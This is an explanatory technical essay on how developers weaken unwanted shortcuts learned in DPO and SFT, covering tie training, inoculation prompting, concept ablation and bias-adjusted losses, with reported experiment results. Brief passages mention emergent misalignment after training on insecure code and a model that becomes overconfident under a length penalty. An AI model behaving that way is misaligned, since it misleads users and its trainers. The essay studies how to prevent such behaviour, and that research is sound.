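Training on pairs of equally good responses can greatly weaken a shortcut that DPO would otherwise teach, but it does not remove one that the model already had. Moya and colleagues proposed *tie training*, which adds such pairs to an ordinary preference dataset, gives them labels that favour neither response on average, and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The tie training in the risk-aversion experiments was a form of SFT, so the analysis below doesn't apply to it.

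### How tie training works

For the date dataset, a developer could take a correct answer to a question that doesn't ask when something happened and write a second version with a needless date. The two versions form a *tie*, a pair of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut. The developer then picks the winner with a coin flip, or includes the pair twice so that each version wins once. DPO trains on the ties and the ordinary pairs together.

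If a tie appears both ways, and m is the margin in favour of the dated version, its average loss is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so it is lowest when training has favoured neither version.

The two labels cancel only at a margin of zero, because DPO gives more weight to a pair the model ranks wrongly than to one it ranks correctly. At a margin of 2, the copy in which the dated version wins raises the margin with a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, while the other copy lowers it with a weight of σ(2), or 0.88.

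In the log-linear model, a tie has no direct effect on the weight for correctness, because both versions are equally correct. A model trained only on ties would therefore not learn the intended preference for correct answers.

Labelling each tie by coin flip has the same effect on average, but one version can win more often by chance. Among 100 ties, it would be normal for the dated version to win 10 more or 10 fewer times than the undated one. A network trained for many epochs might also memorise the coin flips, which it can't do if every tie appears both ways.

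### How far the weight falls

Let a be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set. Let v be the mean squared difference in the shortcut among ordinary pairs, and t the same quantity among ties. Ties have balanced labels, so they add nothing to the push towards the shortcut, but they add to the resistance that grows with its weight. In the small-margin approximation, Moya and colleagues show that the shortcut weight falls to at most this fraction of its former size:

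a × v / [a × v + (1 − a) × t]

With 75% ordinary pairs and a variance ratio t/v of 5, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. The table shows other cases.

| Share of ties | Ties vary the shortcut as much as ordinary pairs (t/v = 1) | Ties vary it more (t/v = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Ties therefore weaken the shortcut most when the two responses differ greatly in it. In linear models with a ratio of 5, the measured reductions matched the formula.

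Ties can also strengthen the intended preference indirectly. In the earlier example, accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.6, and DPO gave accuracy a weight of 0.1625 and length a weight of 0.0625 (times β). If a quarter of the data are ties with a variance ratio of 5, the same balance equations give an accuracy weight of 0.19 and a length weight of 0.017. The accuracy weight rises because some of what accuracy predicts is no longer attributed to length.

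The guarantee is weaker when there are several shortcuts. The theorem then needs an extra technical condition, and it limits only the shortcuts' combined contribution to the margins, so the weight on one of them can still rise. Suppose length and headings are equally useful for predicting the winner, and the differences in length and headings between paired responses have a correlation of 0.8. Ties that differ only in length push the weight on length towards zero, but DPO can then put up to 80% more weight on headings. Ties should therefore also vary related shortcuts.

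A smaller weight may also make little difference to what a model writes. In the earlier example, where 90% of chosen and 60% of rejected responses had dates, the best margin was 1.79. Adding one tie for every three ordinary pairs lowers it to 0.84. But at β = 0.1, a fully trained model would still write about 7,000 dated responses for every undated one, instead of 90 million. Lowering the share of dated responses to 90%, as in the chosen responses, would take almost three ties for every ordinary pair.

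The responses in a tie can differ slightly in quality. Random labels then weaken the core features too, but only a little if the differences are small. In one of the linear experiments, the ties had a variance of 0.1 in each core feature and 5 in each shortcut, compared with 1 for both in the ordinary pairs. If the features were unrelated, replacing a quarter of the data with these near-ties would lower the core weights by about 3% and the shortcut weights by about 62%.

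### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with questions about invented hotels. Each question describes a user and two hotels and asks which is the better choice. Price, distance, star rating and amenities that suit the user determine a hotel's quality. Seven other details don't affect it, including the street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees. In training, these details follow quality almost perfectly, with a correlation strength of 0.99, so better hotels have newer buildings and more staff.

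The researchers trained the model for one epoch on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the data. Each tie pairs two hotels of nearly equal quality and has a random label. In an *informative* tie, one hotel, chosen at random, has the most attractive version of all seven details, and the other has the least attractive. In an *uninformative* tie, the details follow the small remaining difference in quality.

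The table shows accuracy in percent and the shortcut gap in percentage points, using the training-like and reversed tests as its two halves.

| Training | Training-like test | Suppressed test | Reversed test | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92 | 74 | 64 | 28 |
| With informative ties | 92 | 83 | 87 | 6 |
| With uninformative ties | 91 | 82 | 77 | 14 |

Ordinary DPO stayed above chance on the reversed test. A model that followed only the shortcut would have got nearly every pair wrong, so this model had learned both the preference and the shortcut, and it usually followed the preference when they conflicted. Some of the preference may have come from pretraining, since a language model could already have learned that people like cheap hotels near their destination. The results don't include the untuned model's score, which would show how much came from pretraining.

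Informative ties closed most of the shortcut gap without lowering accuracy on the training-like test. Results were less clear on the suppressed test, where informative ties did only about one point better than uninformative ones and the model scored lower than on the reversed test. If the shortcut were a single feature that simply added to or subtracted from the margin, we'd expect the suppressed score to fall between the training-like and reversed scores.

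One possible explanation is that the seven details always change together in informative ties. Such ties can remove the details' combined effect on a model without removing the effect of each one. If the model still favoured new buildings and penalised large lobbies, the two effects could cancel when the details changed together but cause mistakes when they varied separately. This is consistent with the theory, in which ties weaken a shortcut only in the directions in which the tied responses differ.

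The baseline may also contain a small error. The paper reports that ordinary DPO scored 74.0% overall on the suppressed test, but 74.5% where hotel A was correct and 77.8% where hotel B was correct. The overall score should lie between those two, so the true gain from ties could be slightly smaller than the reported scores imply.

A small share of ties gave much of the benefit. In a separate comparison over five seeds, accuracy on the reversed test was 64.1% without ties, about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and 86.4% when they made up half. In the neural-network experiment, accuracy on reversed pairs had stayed near 25% regardless of the amount of ordinary data, but making a quarter of the data ties raised it to about 70%.

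### Which ties help most

A model learns nothing from a tie if its margin on that tie is already zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary pairs alone, measure its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. This requires an additional training run, but measuring the margins takes little compute.

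Ties with large margins help for two reasons. The push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), which grows with the size of the margin before levelling off. A large margin also suggests that the responses differ in the features the model relies on most. If differences in the shortcuts follow a Gaussian distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to

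m × tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The formula describes the effect of giving a tie a small weight in training. Training on one tie also shrinks the margin on similar ties, so the benefits of a large set don't simply add up.

The researchers tested this selection on a new version of the hotel task and on the emoji task, again with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. Each emoji tie paired the same safe response with and without blue diamonds. To make the hotel ties, they copied the winning hotel's profile and replaced its seven irrelevant details with another hotel's. For example, one Holiday Inn Express kept its $101 price and 4.5 stars, but the building's age changed from 19 years to 41 and the number of staff from 130 to 46.

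The shortcut was much stronger in this hotel task. Without ties, the model scored 97.8% on the training-like test but only 30.5% on the reversed one. The two hotel tasks differ in several ways, but one likely cause is that part of each hotel's quality is random and isn't included in the profile. The seven details usually follow total quality, including this hidden part, so they contain information about quality that price, distance and stars don't.

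The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds. Without ties, the suppressed scores were 73.4% for hotels and 71.1% for emojis.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, suppressed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 81.3 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 75.5 | 84.0 |

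For hotels, 500 selected ties worked nearly as well as all 2,000. The rise on both tests shows that the model had not just started avoiding the attractive details. Counterfactual energy also fell, from 27.4 without ties to 5.1 with 500 random ties and 1.4 with 500 selected ones.

The emoji shortcut was harder to remove. Even with all 2,000 ties, accuracy was 92.6% on the training-like test and 75.5% on the reversed one, a gap of 17 points. Training-like accuracy was also 3.5 points lower than without ties. We'd expect some loss when a model relies less on a feature that usually indicates the right answer.

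These scores don't show whether the model became better at recognising safe responses. Accuracy on the suppressed test could have risen just because emojis interfered less with a preference the model already had. Comparing safe and unsafe responses with equal numbers of diamonds, before and after adding ties, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate selection method, which uses gradients to estimate each tie's effect on counterfactual energy. It performed about as well as selecting by margin on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, selecting by margin again outperformed random selection. Accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 12.7% without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with the 500 ties that had the largest margins.

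### Does it just change the data?

Tie training makes a biased dataset less biased, which can look like avoiding the problem. The method's developers agree that it changes the data, but say it is an especially easy way to do so.

Developers could oppose the shortcut more directly by collecting pairs in which the better response has less of it, such as a correct answer without a date and a wrong answer with one. These pairs also teach correctness. But developers have to know about the shortcut to construct them, and too many would teach the model to avoid dates. Ties with balanced labels avoid this risk because they stop weakening the shortcut once the margin reaches zero.

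Developers could also collect varied responses of equal quality without knowing which shortcuts the model has learned. The loss would then discourage the model from relying on any shortcut on which the responses differed. This may be the method's most useful feature, but the hotel and emoji experiments don't test it, because the researchers already knew the shortcuts and designed the ties to target them.

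When the shortcut is unknown, Moya and colleagues suggest either rewriting responses to vary likely candidates, such as length and formatting, or pairing responses written for other prompts. The second approach is less reliable because, as *Selective Tie Learning* points out, such responses generally differ in core features too, so training on them also changes the core weights.

### Who decides that two responses are equal?

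Tie training needs a judge who can recognise equally good responses. Small random errors produce near-ties, which do little harm, but a consistent bias is more serious. For example, a judge who overrates length will call a long answer and a better short answer equal. Labelling these pairs by coin flip can't correct the bias, because the error is in which pairs the judge selected. Pushing the margin to zero on them teaches the model to accept as much loss of quality for extra length as the judge does.

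The developers accept that training on ties can't make a model's preferences more accurate than the judgement used to select the ties. But they argue that careful judgement can still remove a preference for features that fool only a hasty judge. For example, if annotators labelled the ordinary pairs quickly, developers could spend more time checking a smaller set of ties. The developers also argue that ties are safer than asking a judge to pick the better of two nearly equal responses, since a slight bias towards length could decide most of those labels.

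For some shortcuts, we can't make ties from every prompt. "When" questions, like the one about Marc Marquez's debut, need a date in the answer, so they can't provide ties about needless dates. The model has to learn from other questions when a date is needless.

### Was the extra data responsible?

In the first hotel experiment, the model trained with ties saw about 43% more pairs than the model trained without them. The developers give two reasons to think the ties themselves mattered. Adding more ordinary data did not help in the neural-network experiment, and training on informative ties scored 10 points higher on the reversed hotel test than training on the same number of uninformative ties.

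The second reason is more persuasive because it rests on a comparison of equal amounts of data in the same model. But uninformative ties alone raised accuracy by 13 points, and extra training could account for some of that. On the suppressed test, uninformative ties produced nearly all of the gain. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs to the baseline would have been a useful control.

The selection experiments provide better evidence because the models in each comparison had equal numbers of pairs and updates, so extra data can't explain the differences in accuracy. Choosing the 500 ties with the largest margins, rather than 500 at random, raised accuracy on the reversed tests by 17.5 points for hotels and 9.1 for emojis.

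### Shortcuts the model already had

The DPO margin measures change from the reference model, so training on ties limits that change but doesn't make the model equally likely to produce either response. If the reference model is already more likely to produce a dated answer than an equally good undated one, the two-way loss is at its minimum when DPO starts, so training on this tie would leave the preference unchanged.

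Ties can even help preserve a shortcut the model already uses. In an earlier example, the model used a shortcut in 80% of its responses, while the shortcut appeared in 50% of the chosen responses and 80% of the rejected ones. DPO with β = 1 lowered the model's rate to 50%. If a quarter of the training data were ties, the rate would fall only to 65%, because the ties would pull the model back towards the reference.

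If SFT has taught the reference model to include needless dates, ties will therefore help preserve the habit. To remove it, developers would have to correct the SFT examples as well, or use DPO pairs that favour undated answers. The selection experiments can't show whether inherited preferences remained, because they scored each pair by the DPO margin.

Using RLHF instead doesn't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues treat reward learning as the special case of DPO with β = 1 and a reference of zero, so ties push a reward model towards scoring the two responses equally. But the language model trained on those rewards still has its own reference model. In the ideal RLHF solution, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities the reference model gave them.

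Training on ties can undo a shortcut from an earlier DPO run if developers keep the original model as the reference. In the second hotel task, Moya and colleagues compared continuing to train the model that had the shortcut with restarting from the original model. With 100 selected ties, continuing gave 67.3% accuracy on the reversed test and restarting gave 55.9%. With all 2,000 ties, continuing gave 80.2% and restarting gave 95.3%. If the developers had instead used the model with the shortcut as the new reference, the margin on every tie would have started at zero, and the ties would have helped keep the shortcut in place.

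## What other changes to training favour the intended preference?

Developers who can't supply equally good pairs can instead change other parts of training. In SFT, they can ask for the shortcut in the training prompts or block the direction in the model's activations that represents it. In DPO, they can add a term for the shortcut to the loss, or change the labels and weights of particular pairs. Most of these methods weakened the targeted shortcut in experiments, and several kept most of the intended behaviour. But nearly all require developers to know what the shortcut is, and correcting one bias may make another worse.

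### Asking for the shortcut during SFT

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the request out when the model is in use. For the date dataset, they could add "Include a date in your answer" to every training prompt and keep the example answers as they are.

The log-linear model shows why this could work. In the earlier example, SFT raises the model's rate of dates by 30 percentage points, from 60% to the examples' 90%. If the instruction alone raises the rate to 85%, training adds only 5 points. Training still pushes the model just as strongly towards correct answers, as long as the instruction doesn't also make its answers more correct.

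Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a formula for the result:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the examples − level the instruction produces before training)

Here k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. With k = 1, the model in the example ends up including dates 65% of the time instead of 90%. An instruction that produced a date every time would lower the rate to 50%, below its starting value. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of data, instruction and trait, and found that it was usually close to 1.

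They also tested the method on a planted shortcut. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The inoculation prompts described this pattern. When the pattern was reversed and the prompt removed for testing, training with the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

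The inoculated model also beat the untrained one, which suggests that it learned something about sentiment. However, a model can also score well on a reversed test by avoiding the shortcut, so a suppressed test would be needed to show whether the instruction made the model overcorrect.

Developers can screen candidate instructions before training by measuring how much each one widens the shortcut gap. This measure correlated with accuracy after training at 0.90 in the sentiment task, but only at 0.57 in a task on sycophancy in mathematics. There, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

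### Does inoculation keep the intended behaviour?

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it spoke Spanish and almost never capitalised. The model therefore learned mainly the habit that the training prompts had not requested. Such prompts add information missing from the date dataset about which of two coinciding features the developers want.

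The separation was not perfect. Asking for Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, although this did not happen with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

The loss can be much larger when the wanted and unwanted traits overlap. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, empathetic responses with an instruction to be playful, so that it would learn only empathy. It learned neither trait, because the instruction already made its responses more empathetic. When the responses were playful and brief and the instruction was to be brief, the model learned almost no brevity and nearly as much playfulness as it did without the instruction. The same problem could arise with length in preference data, since asking for long answers may also produce thorough ones.

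Suppressed behaviour can also return. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that prompts could bring it back if they shared keywords with the training instruction or even negated it. In the date example, asking the model not to add unnecessary dates could therefore make it add them.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute part of the problem to adding the instruction to every training example, so that the model never sees the wanted behaviour without a request for the unwanted one. Their remedy requires a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted behaviour. They pair the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and add the instruction to the rest.

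In six experiments with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples just as often but keeping the instruction on them helped less, so the choice of prompts mattered as well as the repetition.

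Developers should choose the clean examples cautiously. Treating examples with the unwanted trait as clean made the trait appear much more often, while adding the instruction to clean examples by mistake did little harm. The date dataset already has a suitable subset, because a tenth of its correct answers have no date. But those answers may still contain other shortcuts, which the model would learn under ordinary prompts.

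### Blocking an internal direction

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes a concept from the model's internal activations during training. If h is an activation and u is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the model continues its calculation with

h − (u · h)u

This has no component along the direction u, so training can't lower the loss by relying on u. Developers have to identify u before training, and they stop blocking it afterwards.

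Blocking has worked well against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), none of the model's 2,100 responses were broadly misaligned when a set of directions was blocked during training, compared with 27.5% of responses when a random set of the same size was blocked. But a model that had learned nothing from the training would also give no misaligned answers, so a test also has to measure whether the model learned the intended behaviour.

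Riché and colleagues ran nine experiments with wanted traits such as speaking French and unwanted ones such as sycophancy. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two than the better alternatives, which included inoculation prompting. The confidence intervals were wide, and the results varied considerably between experiments. In three experiments where a prompt could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting.

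Their method for such cases replaces the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. Developers train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, keep it fixed while the model learns the task, and then discard it. The method strongly suppressed the unwanted trait in all three cases. Across all nine experiments, however, its basic version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

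*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) argues against blocking a concept, because this removes it even where the task needs it. Blocking dates, for example, could interfere with learning to answer "when" questions. The paper's alternative leaves the concept in place and prevents training from increasing the model's reliance on it. The method fine-tunes the model once, finds the main direction of change in each weight matrix, then starts again and removes that direction from every update.

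In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, this eliminated the broad misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. The method doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted feature, but it assumes that the feature is similar across the examples and changes the weights much more strongly than the task does. If learning to answer correctly caused the largest change, the method would block that instead. So developers still have to inspect the direction and decide whether they want the model to learn it.

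### Length penalties and bias terms in DPO

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) argues that inoculation prompting and steering a model towards an unwanted concept during training do the same thing, because both account for the concept in advance and leave the model to learn the rest. A similar approach for DPO is to account for the annotators' bias in the loss.

The early versions dealt only with length. In 2024, R-DPO added a margin based on the difference in length between the two responses, and developers set its strength in advance. SamPO, from the same year, compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

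Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, introduce *bias-adjusted DPO*, which works for any attribute that developers can name and detect in a response. The loss on a pair labelled by annotator k is

L = −log σ(margin + θ_k × D)

D is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates θ_k, the annotator's bias, along with the model. If an annotator who favours dated responses chooses one, the bias explains part of the choice, so the model learns less from it, and it learns more when the same annotator chooses the undated response.

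In the earlier data, dates appeared in 90% of chosen and 60% of rejected responses, and DPO's best margin for a date was 1.79. If all annotators share one bias term, θ, the loss is lowest whenever the margin and θ add up to 1.79. A θ of 1.79, which keeps the model's original rate of dates, therefore fits the labels as well as a θ of 0, which gives the same result as ordinary DPO.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels can show how annotators' biases differ, if enough annotators judged the same pairs, but not how large the biases are on average. If every annotator overrates dates, the labels look the same as if dates really made answers better, so developers have to decide which is true.

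In practice, the bias term θ accounts for most of the effect when it starts at zero and the model starts from the reference. One possible reason is that in the log-linear model, with plain gradient descent and equal learning rates, each step changes the margin for dates only β² times as much as it changes θ. At β = 0.1, θ would account for 99% of the total. A neural network has many parameters that can affect the margin, so the network's share could be larger than in the log-linear model.

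Ferrara and colleagues first tested this on responses signed with names that suggest a gender and a race, using simulated annotators who favoured certain names. At 0.5 billion parameters, the probability of a woman's name was 50% in the reference model, 96% after DPO and 55% after bias-adjusted DPO. With the signatures removed, a reward model rated the two trained models' responses about equally, and above the reference model's. The correction therefore seems to have kept DPO's improvement in quality.

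They also used real judgements from 227 annotators. The table shows results for length in the same small model. The accuracy gap, in percentage points, is how much better the model predicts annotators' choices when the responses differ substantially in length than when they don't.

| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | not reported |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 341 | 1.9 |
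| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 |

Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a new bias towards short responses. But a model with no length bias should have a negative gap if the annotators are biased. Suppose one response is always better by 1 in log-odds, and annotators add 1 for the longer response. A model that always picks the better response agrees with them 73% of the time when the lengths are equal. When the lengths differ, it agrees 88% of the time if the better response is longer and 50% of the time if it is shorter. If these two cases are equally common, the average is 69%, which is 4 points lower than for equal lengths, so the gap is −4 points. R-DPO may therefore have come closer to removing the bias than bias-adjusted DPO did, but we can't tell from the gap without knowing how length relates to quality in these pairs.

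Bias-adjusted DPO also keeps an inherited shortcut by default, because it leaves the model near the reference model's rate. Developers can set a different target rate, but they have to choose it themselves.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

*Style-Debiased DPO* targets style as a whole, so developers don't need to list individual style features. It is meant to teach a model facts from documents. The chosen response is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own answer to the same question. In one dataset, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct, so they differed from the reference answers mainly in style. Ordinary DPO would push the model away from those correct answers.

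The method uses a judge model to find pairs whose rejected response is factually correct, and reverses their labels instead of adding new pairs. If p is the share of pairs whose rejected response is factually wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With 100 factual pairs and 200 style-only pairs, p is 1/3 and the weight is 1/2. The 200 reversed pairs then have a total weight of 100, so they push away from the reference style as strongly as the 100 factual pairs push towards it.

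This cancellation works only if the style difference is the same in every pair. If the model rambles mainly when it is wrong, the pairs with wrong answers will differ more in length, and reversing the other pairs won't cancel that difference.

Even when the assumption holds, the cancellation is exact only at the start of training. As the model learns the facts, DPO gives less weight to the factual pairs, while the reversed pairs keep training the model against the reference style. Suppose the facts contribute 2 to the margin on each factual pair and nothing on the reversed ones. The two effects then balance when the reference style contributes −1. By that point the model has a bias against the reference style, so training has to stop early.

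The new method improved accuracy on questions about the documents, but ordinary DPO with the same chosen answers did not. On a benchmark of facts that change over time, the model reached 98.2% accuracy and could give either the old or the new fact, depending on the period in the question. Developers need a judge that can recognise correct answers, which is easier for facts than for values such as risk aversion.

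### Pairs that oppose a named shortcut

Developers who know what the shortcut is can counter it by adding preference pairs in which the better response has less of the shortcut feature, such as a correct answer without a date paired with a wrong answer that has one. The effect depends heavily on how many of these pairs they add.

In the data with dates in 90% of chosen and 60% of rejected responses, only the chosen response is dated in 36 of every 100 pairs, and only the rejected response in 6. If we consider only the effect of dates, adding 30 opposing pairs per 100 original pairs brings both counts to 36, and DPO leaves the model's rate of dates unchanged. With 60 opposing pairs, the best margin is ln(36/66), or about −0.61. At β = 0.1, full training would then reduce a model's rate of dates from 60% to less than 1%.

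Developers have to identify the shortcut to tell which response has less of it, and the pairs counteract only that shortcut. For example, if the correct answers in the new pairs still copy more words from the passage than the incorrect ones, training on them will weaken the preference for dates but reinforce copying.

### Does correcting one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a model shifts its reliance from one unwanted feature to another. Their main evidence is the reinforcement learning experiment in which a length penalty shortened responses and lowered accuracy on trivia. The model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether the model was right. The score for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on multiple-choice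 questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and those questions would have missed the problem.

However, the penalty did not change how the reward model scored confident answers. The model being trained could shorten its responses by removing expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score poorly anyway. Its behaviour changed because shorter answers are often more confident.

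In DPO, correcting for one feature can raise the weight on another, depending on the method. In the earlier example with length and headings, ties that opposed only length could shift weight to headings, because the model could no longer use length to predict the labels. With a bias term for length, the loss still accounts for the effect of length on the choices, so in the log-linear model the optimal weight on headings is the same as in ordinary DPO. This doesn't remove an existing bias towards headings, and the model may still use headings more or less often if its shorter answers have a different format.

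Ferrara and colleagues found that correcting length did not reliably correct formatting. SamPO left an accuracy gap of 5.3 points for formatting in the small model, close to DPO's 6.6, but it also failed to shorten responses. With R-DPO at its published strength, 70% of responses had Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after DPO. This setting also cut the average response to 138 tokens, so it had damaged the model in other ways. At the weaker strength in the table, the share was 63%, well within the variation between DPO runs.

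The experiment with names gives clearer evidence that a bias can remain after training. When the researchers declared only one of the two name attributes, training removed only part of the bias on that attribute, and the model kept its bias on the other. Developers therefore can't expect a correction for one attribute to fix another. The results are weaker evidence that the correction makes the other bias worse.

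### How to test a correction

A correction that reduces length bias across all responses can still create a bias between responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing length bias from the scores of five reward models. Across all responses, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the bias was stronger than the original within-prompt correlation. Developers should therefore check for bias among responses to the same prompt, since training compares those responses.

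Tests on a fixed set of responses, however detailed, are not enough to predict whether a correction will work. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases that differed only in the reference model. Every such test gave the same result in all four, even if the tester knew the true quality of each response. After training, the correction succeeded in the first case, succeeded but also changed another unwanted feature in the second, shifted the problem to another feature in the third, and only lowered quality in the fourth.

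They recommend examining models' responses after training with and without the correction, using at least two different reference models. For each, they suggest measuring true quality, the targeted shortcut and other likely shortcuts, always including length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

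The measure of quality must not reward the shortcut. Ferrara and colleagues could remove signatures before scoring the responses, but had no similar way to remove the effect of length. In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model's scores ranked the training methods in order of response length, so a corrected model might score lower only because its answers were shorter. Comparing correct and incorrect answers of equal length would avoid this problem.

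Inoculated models need testing under several kinds of prompt, including ones that resemble or negate the training instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained entirely on clean examples. Under a standard prompt, the unwanted trait was about as rare in both. Across a wider range of prompts that didn't ask for the trait, it was still more common in their models.
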